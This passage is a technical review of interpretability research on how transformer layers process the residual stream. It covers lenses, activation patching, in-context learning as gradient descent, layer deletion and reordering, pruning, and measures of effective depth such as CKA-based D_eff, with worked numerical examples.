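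Their strongest experiment used activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another and needs no lens. They copied the state at the answer position in a run on a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but when they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative", which makes no sense for an MMLU question.

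Attention easily explains the early result, which looks like recovery from a disturbance, because the layers above the patch can still attend to the rest of the MMLU prompt. The later result indicates that, by some middle layer, the state at the answer position determines which kind of answer the model will give. It doesn't show that the layers above then choose between the options, as Gupta and colleagues propose, because the state might already contain the choice. They checked only whether the output was a sentiment word, not whether it was the right one for the original question.

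The tuned lens located the switch at about the same depth as patching did in three of the models. It failed for Llama 3 8B, where words like "neutral" and lower-case letters ranked among the top guesses and made the switch appear too late. Overall, these experiments support the view that the models work in roughly ordered stages, determining the type of answer before the answer itself. This is closer to staged computation than to many layers making the same kind of small correction.

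### Gradient descent inside the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more specific account of this ability, in which each layer carries out one training step on those examples.

They proved that this is possible for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Suppose the examples are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to find a $W$ such that $y = Wx$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$ and $N$ examples, predicts

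$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{test}).$$

This has the form of attention, with the new input $x_{test}$ as the query, the example inputs as keys and the example answers as values. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and $\eta = 0.2$, the layer computes $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

The layer also subtracts its predictions for the examples from their answers, reducing the answers from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights uses these remainders to add 1.5 to the prediction, and a third adds 0.75. The prediction goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6.

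This is a precise form of iterated refinement, but it has no attractor. Each correction depends only on the examples, so an error of 1 added after the first layer would persist, and the prediction would approach 7.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems of this sort and found that it matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly, even on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described these models well, although a five-layer model needed a separate step size and transformation for each layer. The researchers caution that their results cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

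Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found a different algorithm in a GPT-2-style model trained on similar problems. The model's predictions improved from layer to layer like those of Iterative Newton's method, which gradually improves an estimate of a matrix's inverse. In the simplest case, starting from an error of 0.5, a gradient method might halve the error at each step and reach about 0.06 after three steps, while Newton's method squares the error each time and reaches about 0.004. Each middle layer improved the predictions about as much as three Newton steps, and some improved them as much as hundreds of gradient steps.

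Dai and colleagues claimed that, in GPT-like models trained on ordinary text, examples in a prompt alter the model's internal states much as fine-tuning on them would. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined this claim in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found that the original similarity measure could give a score of 0.25 to two unrelated random changes. On a corrected measure of changes in attention output, where 1 would be a perfect match, the trained model scored 0.05 on a set of film reviews, while an untrained model, which can't learn from examples, scored 0.09. When they compared attention scores, the trained model matched fine-tuning more closely than the untrained one on some datasets but not on others.

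Deutch and colleagues also point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes layer 5 using gradients from all the layers above it, while in a forward pass layer 5 receives no information from those layers. To match this constraint, they designed a version of fine-tuning that decodes each layer's output with the logit lens and trains the layer on that prediction alone. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

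Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while language models are often sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. In a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would also make the key and query matrices more than 99.99% zeros, far more than the real matrices contain. Shen and colleagues still call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis. Their evidence counts against plain gradient descent but leaves room for some other step-by-step learning procedure.

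### Does the model use the guess that the lens decodes?

The main objection to evidence from lenses is that they can show steady progress that plays no part in the model's own computation. The tuned lens is trained separately at each layer to match the final answer, so it will use anything in the state that correlates with that answer. Suppose one component of the state records that the text mentions France, but the later layers don't use it. The lens can still learn to turn that component into a higher score for "Paris". Fu and colleagues retrained the output step for every layer, so a milder version of this objection applies to their results. In their comparison, however, the predictions of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, didn't improve across layers, so steady progress isn't inevitable.

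Belrose and colleagues replied with causal tests. They searched for the directions in the state whose erasure most changed the lens's output, then erased the same directions in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, which is the pattern the unused record of France would produce.

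They also replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text and compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. In Pythia 160M, the changes agreed better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Agreement was weaker in earlier layers, where the lens contributes most to the interpretation.

These tests show that the model uses the information the lens reads, but not that it uses that information as a draft prediction. Suppose the later layers use an earlier layer's encoding of France to look up the capital. Erasing that encoding would lower the score for "Paris" in both the lens and the model, so the causal test would still succeed. The lens would show "Paris" as an early guess, even though the model had so far computed only the country.

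## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or repeated?

Besides reading a model's states with lenses, researchers can change the stack itself by deleting a layer, swapping two neighbouring layers, copying one layer's weights over another's, or running a layer again.

The attractor, refinement and staged descriptions predict different results, as does a fourth possibility, that layers do different jobs without needing each other's output. Suppose the state is (0, 0), layer A adds (1, 0) and layer B adds (0, 1). The result is (1, 1) in either order, so swapping the layers is harmless even though they do different things. Replacing B with a copy of A gives (2, 0) instead.

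| | Delete a layer | Swap neighbours | Copy one layer over another | Run a layer again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at a fixed point | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Similar refinement steps | small loss | almost no effect | almost no effect | harmless unless it overshoots |
| Different, independent jobs | one job missing | almost no effect | one job missing, another done twice | one job done twice |
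| Staged computation | later steps fail | fails if one layer needs the other's result | later steps fail | probably harmful |

The first row applies when all the affected layers share the fixed point. In the second row, repeating a layer is harmless if each layer corrects part of the remaining error, but a layer that always adds 0.1 would overshoot if repeated.

### Many short paths

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained an image classifier with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted one block at a time. Deleting a block noticeably affected accuracy only if that block reduced the image's resolution, and the effect was modest. VGG, an older design without residual connections, fell to chance accuracy when they deleted any one of its 15 layers.

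They explained the difference by expanding the residual equation. For two blocks it becomes

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\bigl(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\bigr).$$

In a residual network with two blocks, the input can reach the output through both blocks, through either one alone, or through neither. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ such paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

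Most paths pass through about half the blocks. But the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through, so nearly all of it came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Training only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, which favours short paths, gave an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training.

Deletion mostly removes long paths. After deleting $d$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

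$$\binom{n-d}{x}\bigg/\binom{n}{x}.$$

Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the five-block paths but only 0.04% of the 27-block paths. The deletion raised the error rate to around 20%. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually. Veit and colleagues therefore compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on an answer.

The comparison is loose, because $f_2$ is nonlinear and its output doesn't split into separate contributions from $y_0$ and $f_1(y_0)$. Counting paths also can't explain why some blocks matter more than others, since deleting any block removes exactly half the paths. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, add that the ensemble starts out mostly at less than half the network's depth and gets deeper during training.

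### Deleting and swapping single layers

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models of 12 to 48 layers, either deleting a layer or swapping it with the next one, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

That range can't include the first layer. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models but not in GPT-2. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, traced the last layer's importance in Llama 2 7B to its MLP. Deleting that MLP raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.60 to 12.35, while deleting the last layer's attention raised it only to 7.65.

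Lad and colleagues used the uneven damage, along with other measurements, as evidence for their four stages:

1. Detokenization (joining word fragments): attention in the early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from a word's earlier fragments to its last one.
2. Feature engineering (building up features of the text): a simple classifier trained on the states can best tell a river bank from a robbed bank around the middle of the stack, where the logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions.
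3. Prediction ensembling (forming candidate predictions): from about halfway up, more and more MLP neurons raise the scores of particular tokens, with the highest density at about 85% of the depth.
4. Residual sharpening (removing unlikely candidates): neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber the others in the last few layers, and the MLPs' outputs grow larger.

The robustness of the middle layers is weak evidence about the order of these stages, because swapping two neighbours usually moves them within one stage. Lad and colleagues' comparison of MLP outputs in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL is more informative. When they moved a layer one place earlier in the feature engineering stage, its MLP's output was closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own usual output, as would be expected if the layers performed similar refinement steps. In the third stage, the MLPs'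 outputs changed little after a swap and were nearly perpendicular to their neighbours' outputs, which suggests that these MLPs are more specialised.

### Why swaps do less harm than deletions

In the middle of the stack, Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, and they suggest that some of the model's operations work in either order. Small updates could produce the same result. Let two neighbouring layers have updates $f$ and $g$, and let the matrices $F$ and $G$ describe how each update responds to a small change in the state $h$. Swapping the layers changes the result by approximately

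$$G\,f(h) - F\,g(h),$$

whereas deleting the second layer removes its whole update. If the updates are small and not very sensitive to their input, the swap error is the product of two small quantities.

For example, suppose one layer adds 0.1 and the other adds a tenth of the current state. Starting from 1, the two orders give 1.21 and 1.20, while deleting either layer gives 1.10. The layers compute different things and their order matters, but swapping them changes the result by only 0.01. If both updates were ten times as large, the two orders would give 4 and 3.

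Tolerance of swaps is therefore consistent with refinement, independent work, or even staged computation whose later steps depend only slightly on earlier ones. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) uses a more informative test, comparing the effect of swapping two layers with that of copying one over the other. It measures how far each change moves the model's output distribution, using the same divergence $D_{KL}$ that is used to train the tuned lens. If the layers do different jobs in no particular order, swapping them should change the output much less than copying one over the other.

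In GPT-2 Medium, the tests largely agreed. Of its 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, 22 had a copying mismatch below 0.10, even in the worse of the two copying directions, and the exception involved the first layer. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the same measure averaged about 1.13, even after Garcia excluded three pairs without a finite result, so its neighbouring layers are evidently much poorer substitutes for one another than GPT-2 Medium's. In two Pythia models, the gap between copying and swapping grew during training. This would be expected if layers acquired different functions without becoming equally dependent on their order. It fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that computations in the second half of the stack depend little on each other.

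The choice of test also affects which layers seem expendable. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 17, chosen using the swap test, raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing layer 7, chosen using a standard measure of similarity between layers' states, raised it by 9.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the copying mismatches were smaller, and the copying and swap tests worked equally well for choosing which layers to remove. A small copying mismatch doesn't prove that two layers do the same job, since replacing one tiny update with another changes little.

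### Rearranging the middle of the stack

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed progressively wider ranges of middle layers in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They tested six arrangements without retraining. From least to most harmful across their benchmarks, these were:

1. running the layers in parallel, averaging their outputs, and repeating this three times
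2. running them in random order
3. running them in reverse
4. running them in parallel once
5. skipping them
6. replacing them all with copies of the centre layer

The last result is evidence against both a shared fixed point and interchangeable refinement steps. Skipping layers and replacing them with copies of the centre layer both remove those layers' contributions, so the extra damage from copying must come from the repeated centre layer. Sun and colleagues found that its repeated updates pushed the state out of its usual range, whereas at a shared fixed point they would have left the state unchanged.

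Running the layers in random or reverse order worked better than skipping them, so layers still contribute usefully when they receive unfamiliar states. This is consistent with the layers doing different jobs that are mostly independent of each other. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

The parallel results are harder to interpret. If each layer's output includes the state from the residual connection, as it normally does, averaging the outputs of $M$ layers gives

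$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h).$$

The layers then contribute only $1/M$ of their combined update. With ten layers, one round supplies a tenth of it and three rounds roughly three tenths. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. They had tried looping because a layer might contribute only after others have supplied a suitable input, but the proportionality could instead arise because the extra rounds restore the update to its normal size.

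### Removing blocks of layers

Engineers delete layers to make models cheaper to run, a practice called pruning. For each layer, Men and colleagues calculate

$$BI_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(h_l, h_{l+1})\bigr],$$

which is small when the layer barely changes the state's direction, and they remove the layers with the lowest scores. Removing 10 of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 55.0% to 54.7% in their main results (their introduction gives 52.2%). Llama 2 7B lost about 1.4 points after a similar cut, but its score for summarising news articles collapsed from 19.4 to 0.7.

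Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a whole block at once. They choose the block whose input and output point in the most similar directions, so the next layer receives a fairly familiar state. They then usually repair the join with a little further training. MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing:

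| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen family | about 20% |

Even with the repair, though, the models' loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with each layer removed, so the missing layers had been contributing to the models' predictions. An MMLU question has only four possible answers, so a model can become less accurate in general and still rank the right letter first.

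There may also be no fixed set of redundant layers. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that the layers that seem redundant in Llama and Qwen models differ substantially depending on the objective used to select them.

### Greater damage to mathematics

Sun and colleagues found that running middle layers in parallel reduced performance gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, where the drop was much worse. In one example, Llama 2 7B with its middle layers in parallel set up a shopping calculation correctly but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142. The unmodified model got both right.

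One explanation is that arithmetic needs layers to run in order because later layers use results from earlier ones. Another is that errors have more chances to accumulate in long answers. If a modified model has an independent 95% chance of keeping each token unchanged, it has only a 0.6% chance of reproducing a 100-token answer exactly.

Gromov and colleagues tested the effect of answer length by having a pruned Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. MMLU accuracy still held up over a wide range of pruning, while GSM8K scores fell as soon as any layers were removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that deleting single layers at particular depths in Qwen and Llama models sharply lowers GSM8K and coding scores, while summarisation is less affected. The models also got worse at arithmetic in a test that didn't require them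 to generate text, so long answers can't fully explain the losses.

These results favour some staged computation, but arithmetic is also sensitive to small errors. Even if no layer depended on another, a slightly disturbed state might still favour the right multiple-choice letter but produce a wrong digit. The results also don't divide cleanly between reasoning and knowledge tasks. Sun and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, among the tasks that tolerate reordering, but Gromov and colleagues found that any pruning harmed it. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that deleting layers from Llama 3.1 8B harms multiple-choice mathematics across more of the stack than it harms HellaSwag, although removing an early layer lowers the standard mathematics score by at most about six percentage points.

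### Running layers again

Repeating layers is another way to test whether the state has settled, because a settled state would give the same prediction as before. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. In the second half of the stack, this made predictions more confident, as would be expected if those layers sharpen the prediction each time they run. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores. Sun and colleagues repeated layers two or three times in Llama 2 7B and found no improvement over the normal model.

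In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make repeating layers useful without further training. They first took every possible block of consecutive layers in Gemma 2 2B and ran it three times. Repeating any block lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and repeating some blocks reduced it almost to chance.

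Their solution is to average the state after each extra pass with the earlier ones. If $h^{(0)}$ is the normal state at the end of the block and $F$ is another pass through it, then

$$h^{(t)} = F(\hat{h}^{(t-1)}), \qquad \hat{h}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}.$$

Suppose the normal state is 10 and each pass multiplies it by 1.2. Two extra passes give 14.4 without averaging and about 11.7 with it. Averaging therefore keeps the state closer to the range the later layers normally receive.

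Lys and colleagues used WinoGrande to choose the best block for each model, usually about 40–60% of the way up the stack, and kept that block for the other tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with this form of averaging.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC Easy (science) | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
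| ARC Challenge (science) | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | not reported |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

Every change is smaller than its score's margin of error. The largest gain with any of their methods was 1.36 points, for Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K, where the margin of error was about 1.2 points. The WinoGrande gains are probably too high because the researchers used that test to choose the blocks. Llama 3 8B, which uses the ordinary Pre-LN design, improved less consistently than Gemma 2, which also normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP.

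Gemma's mostly positive results are consistent with a little extra refinement. As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size, and the models usually did slightly worse than with looping. But the noise changed no score by more than 0.8 points, so the averaged loops disturbed the models too little to strongly test whether their states had settled.

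## What is effective depth, and how is it measured?

The number of layers in a model's architecture is its nominal depth. Because models can often lose several layers at little cost, researchers also try to estimate effective depth, or how much of the stack does useful work. They use the phrase for at least three quantities:

- the layer at which some measurement of the states or updates changes character
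- the number of distinguishable states that the residual stream passes through
- the improvement in predictions that comes from having more layers

Effective depth can be a position in the stack, a count or a change in performance, so reported values can differ widely. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) puts the transition in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B at layer 30, 40 or 45, depending on the measurement. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) calculates an effective depth of 1.18 for the 40-layer OLMo-2-13B. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines effective depth by the benefit of extra layers under a controlled computing budget.

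### How much each layer changes the stream

Much of this work builds on Csordás and colleagues, who asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most of their measurements on ten random GSM8K problems. They repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models, and the conference version adds OLMo 2.

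They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the state it joins:

$$\frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}.$$

This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the stack, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

An update can be important even if the ratio of its length to the state's is small. Suppose the state is (100, 1), and the model answers "Paris" if the second number is positive and "London" if it is negative. An update of (0, −2) has about 2% of the state's length, but it changes the answer from "Paris" to "London".

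The second measurement was the cosine between each update and the state. If features have perpendicular directions, a cosine of zero means the layer writes a new feature, a negative cosine means it erases one, and a positive cosine means it strengthens one that is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero in the first layer, positive for a few layers, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive around the middle, where the updates also became smaller relative to the state.

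Csordás and colleagues point out two limits of this reading. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. A layer can also do several things at once. If the state is (1, 0) and the update is (0.1, 1), the cosine is about 0.1, which would be read as strengthening even though nearly all of the update is new.

### Do later layers use the result?

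To test whether layers build on each other, the researchers skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed. With $\bar{h}$ for the states in the altered run, the measure is

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds the same update with or without layer $s$. A value of 0.5 means that the update changes by half its length.

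They recorded the maximum over all tokens and prompts because the model might use some late layers only rarely, when a calculation needs them. An average would hide such cases. If the value is 0.9 at one token and 0.05 at 999 others, the average is about 0.051. A low maximum is more convincing than a low average because it means the influence was low at every token tested. But ten problems may not include the kind of text where a rarely used layer matters, and a high maximum may reflect only one unusual token.

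Skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. So the second-half layers matter for the current token but have little effect on later computation. For example, two late layers might use information already in the state to raise the score of "Paris", the first by 2 points and the second by 3. Skipping the first would lower the score by 2, but the second would still add 3.

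In another version, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Except for a few layers near the top, layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these tokens. They conclude that the second-half layers refine the current prediction and don't compute intermediate results for reuse.

Some of this decline with depth would occur in any transformer. An update from layer 10 of an 80-layer model can reach later tokens through attention in about 70 layers. An update from layer 75 can reach them through only a few, and the last layer's update can't reach them. Second-half layers also have little influence on the layers above them at the same token. This is better evidence that the layers work independently, because the layers above could have used those updates.

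Independence is also only a general tendency. When the researchers removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, they found scattered pairs of layers with strong direct links, some far apart in the stack. Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the usual pattern. Its early layers seemed to work independently until around layer 40 of 64, where one layer collected most of the information from earlier tokens.

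### Matching a small model to a larger one

Csordás and colleagues also compared the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's state on the same text. If the larger model's extra layers did new computation, some of its states should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one.

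Layers at the same relative depth in the small and large models predicted each other best, so the middle of the small model corresponds roughly to the middle of the large one. The researchers infer that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one, taking smaller steps through the same kind of computation.

They tested only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. The error measure could also miss new computation. It divides the prediction error by the length of the whole state, which includes everything earlier layers wrote. If old information contributes a length of 10 and a new result contributes a perpendicular length of 1, a map that misses the new result completely has an error of only about 10%. The diagonal shows that the two models process text in a similar order, but it is weaker evidence that the larger one computes nothing new.

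### One transition, several depths

Hu and colleagues quantified the change around the middle of the stack using three thresholds. The table gives the layer, counting from zero, at which two models crossed each threshold on GSM8K. The smaller is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

| Threshold | Qwen2.5-14B, 48 layers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 28 layers |
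|---|---|---|
| Cosine between update and state turns positive | 30 | 16 |
| Logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 40 | 1 |
| Logit lens's top five tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3 | 45 | 23 |

In the larger model, the transition comes after 65% to 96% of the layers. The value of 1 for the smaller model is hard to believe, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. Because the threshold is set at half the maximum, one extreme value in an early layer could shift it a lot.

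The cosine threshold marks where updates start to point along the existing state, and the other two mark where the logit lens gives something close to the final answer. None of them marks where useful work ends. They can be useful for comparing a model with itself under different conditions, such as easier and harder problems, if the thresholds stay the same.

### New updates can make a state look settled

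Adding vectors can produce small relative updates and nearly identical successive states even if every layer contributes something completely new, so these signs alone don't show that the stream is converging.

Suppose the state starts at zero and each layer adds an update of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras's theorem, the state has length $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ updates. The next update has a relative size of $1/\sqrt{l}$, and the cosine between the old state and the new one is $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$.

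| Updates so far | Relative size of the next update | Cosine between successive states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.894 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.970 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.992 |

By the 64th update, the state seems to have almost stopped changing, but every update still moves it a distance of 1 in a new direction. A high cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore poor evidence for an attractor or for repeated refinement.

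The construction doesn't explain all the measurements of Llama 3.1 70B. Under the construction, the relative size of the updates would decline gradually from 0.16 at layer 40 to 0.11 at layer 80, without the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues saw. The cosine between the update and the state would also stay at zero instead of changing sign.

Real models also differ from the construction in their step sizes. In Pythia models of different depths, Liu and colleagues found that the average angle between successive states in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If the updates were perpendicular and equal in size, the angle would be inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. Deeper models therefore seem to take smaller steps than accumulation alone would produce.

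### Counting distinguishable states

Gahtan and colleagues built this kind of accumulation into a measure called $D_{\text{eff}}$. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each model and averaged the states of all the tokens in a passage, which gave one vector per passage at each layer. They then compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same passages in relation to each other. If $H_i$ contains the vectors from layer $i$, one per row, with the average passage subtracted, then

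$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)=\frac{\|H_j^\top H_i\|_F^2}{\|H_i^\top H_i\|_F\,\|H_j^\top H_j\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0, for unrelated arrangements, to 1, for arrangements that differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall change of scale.

The measure combines the CKA values of every pair of layers. For a model with $L$ layers, the formula simplifies to

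$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1+\frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)}.$$

Statisticians use a similar formula to calculate how many independent observations a correlated series is equivalent to. $D_{\text{eff}}$ equals $L$ if all the layers are unrelated, because every CKA in the sum is 0, and it equals 1 if they all arrange the passages identically, because every CKA is 1.

The perpendicular updates from the previous example give a surprisingly low value. Over many passages, the equivalent assumption is that every layer's update varies in the same way from passage to passage but is uncorrelated with the other layers' updates. The CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ is then $i/j$ for $i < j$, because the later state contains $j$ updates and shares $i$ of them with the earlier one. Putting this into the formula gives

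$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1+\frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j}\frac{i}{j}} = \frac{L}{1+\frac{L-1}{2}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

With 32 layers the result is 1.94, and it stays below 2 however many layers there are. The value is low because each state still contains all the earlier updates. The formula can give much higher values, and when Gahtan and colleagues made the states, rather than the updates, unrelated to each other, $D_{\text{eff}}$ was 99.6% of the number of layers.

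They used $2L/(L+1)$ as a reference for sixteen language models, of which fifteen fell 21–44% below it. Six of the sixteen were:

| Model | Layers | Reference | $D_{\text{eff}}$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 44% below |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 40% below |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% below |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% below |
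| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 18% above |

Gemma's high value seems to come from the way the method averages tokens. The first token's state was up to 11 times as long as the others, so it could dominate the average. When the researchers rescaled every token's state to the same length before averaging, Gemma's value fell to 34% below the reference, and the values for all the other models were also below the reference.

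### Why the values fall below the reference

One possible explanation is that real updates differ in size, so that a few large ones dominate the stream. Another is that the embedding stays in the stream throughout and makes all the states alike. Gahtan and colleagues calculated new references that included each model's measured update sizes and its embedding, but still assumed uncorrelated updates. All sixteen models remained 17–77% below these references.

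When the reference included the measured similarity between updates, the models' actual values were 3–89% above it rather than below it. Correlated updates are therefore enough to explain the original gap, although the real states are more varied than a calculation based only on update sizes and average similarities predicts.

Layers with "correlated" updates don't necessarily repeat each other. In six of the models, the average CKA between neighbouring updates was between 0.60 and 0.85, whereas Liu and colleagues found that they point in only weakly related directions. Both can be true because CKA ignores direction. Suppose one layer adds $(s, 0)$ and the next adds $(0, s)$, where $s$ measures how formal a passage is. The updates are perpendicular for every passage, but their CKA is 1 because both arrange the passages by formality. The second layer could be copying information to where later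 layers can use it.

Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low $D_{\text{eff}}$ as unused depth. Even for the construction in which every layer adds something new, dividing $D_{\text{eff}}$ by the number of layers gives only 0.061. Llama 3.1 8B's ratio of 0.046, over 32 layers, therefore doesn't show that the model uses less than 5% of its depth.

They also compared trained models with randomly initialised copies, and the ratio $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ never differed by more than 0.018. They take this to suggest that the architecture largely determines the ratio's order of magnitude. The difference is more significant than it looks, because $D_{\text{eff}}$ varies little. Training raised it from about 1.11 to 1.47 in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it from about 1.51 to 1.08 in Qwen3.5-2B, a change of around 30% in each case.

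A higher $D_{\text{eff}}$ is not always better. In a 12-layer model trained on Shakespeare, the researchers scaled down the residual stream before adding each new attention or MLP output. Scaling it to 75% left $D_{\text{eff}}$ almost unchanged, while scaling it to 25% nearly tripled $D_{\text{eff}}$ but produced a model that learned little more than how common each character is. In a separate test, removing layers chosen by their effect on $D_{\text{eff}}$ did far more damage than removing layers chosen by the cosine score of Men and colleagues.

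### What similarity between states can miss

Because CKA ignores rotations, $D_{\text{eff}}$ can miss changes that alter a model's answer. Suppose a state has two numbers, the scores for "Paris" and "London", in that order. A layer that rotates every state by 90 degrees would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and switch the prediction from "Paris" to "London". If every layer did this, $D_{\text{eff}}$ would still be 1. Averaging over the tokens in a passage also hides what happens at the one token where the model has to produce "Paris".

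Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure dependence between layers more directly. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the update functions of two layers, with $i$ before $j$, the part of $j$'s update that depends on $i$ is

$$f_j\bigl(h+f_i(h)\bigr)-f_j(h).$$

For example, if the state is 2, the first layer adds 1, and the second adds a tenth of the square of its input. The second layer adds 0.9 when it follows the first but only 0.4 without it, so the remaining 0.5 requires both layers. Kim and Lim divide this 0.5 by the second layer's actual update of 0.9, which gives 0.56. For larger groups of layers, they subtract everything that smaller groups can produce, leaving only what requires every layer in the group.

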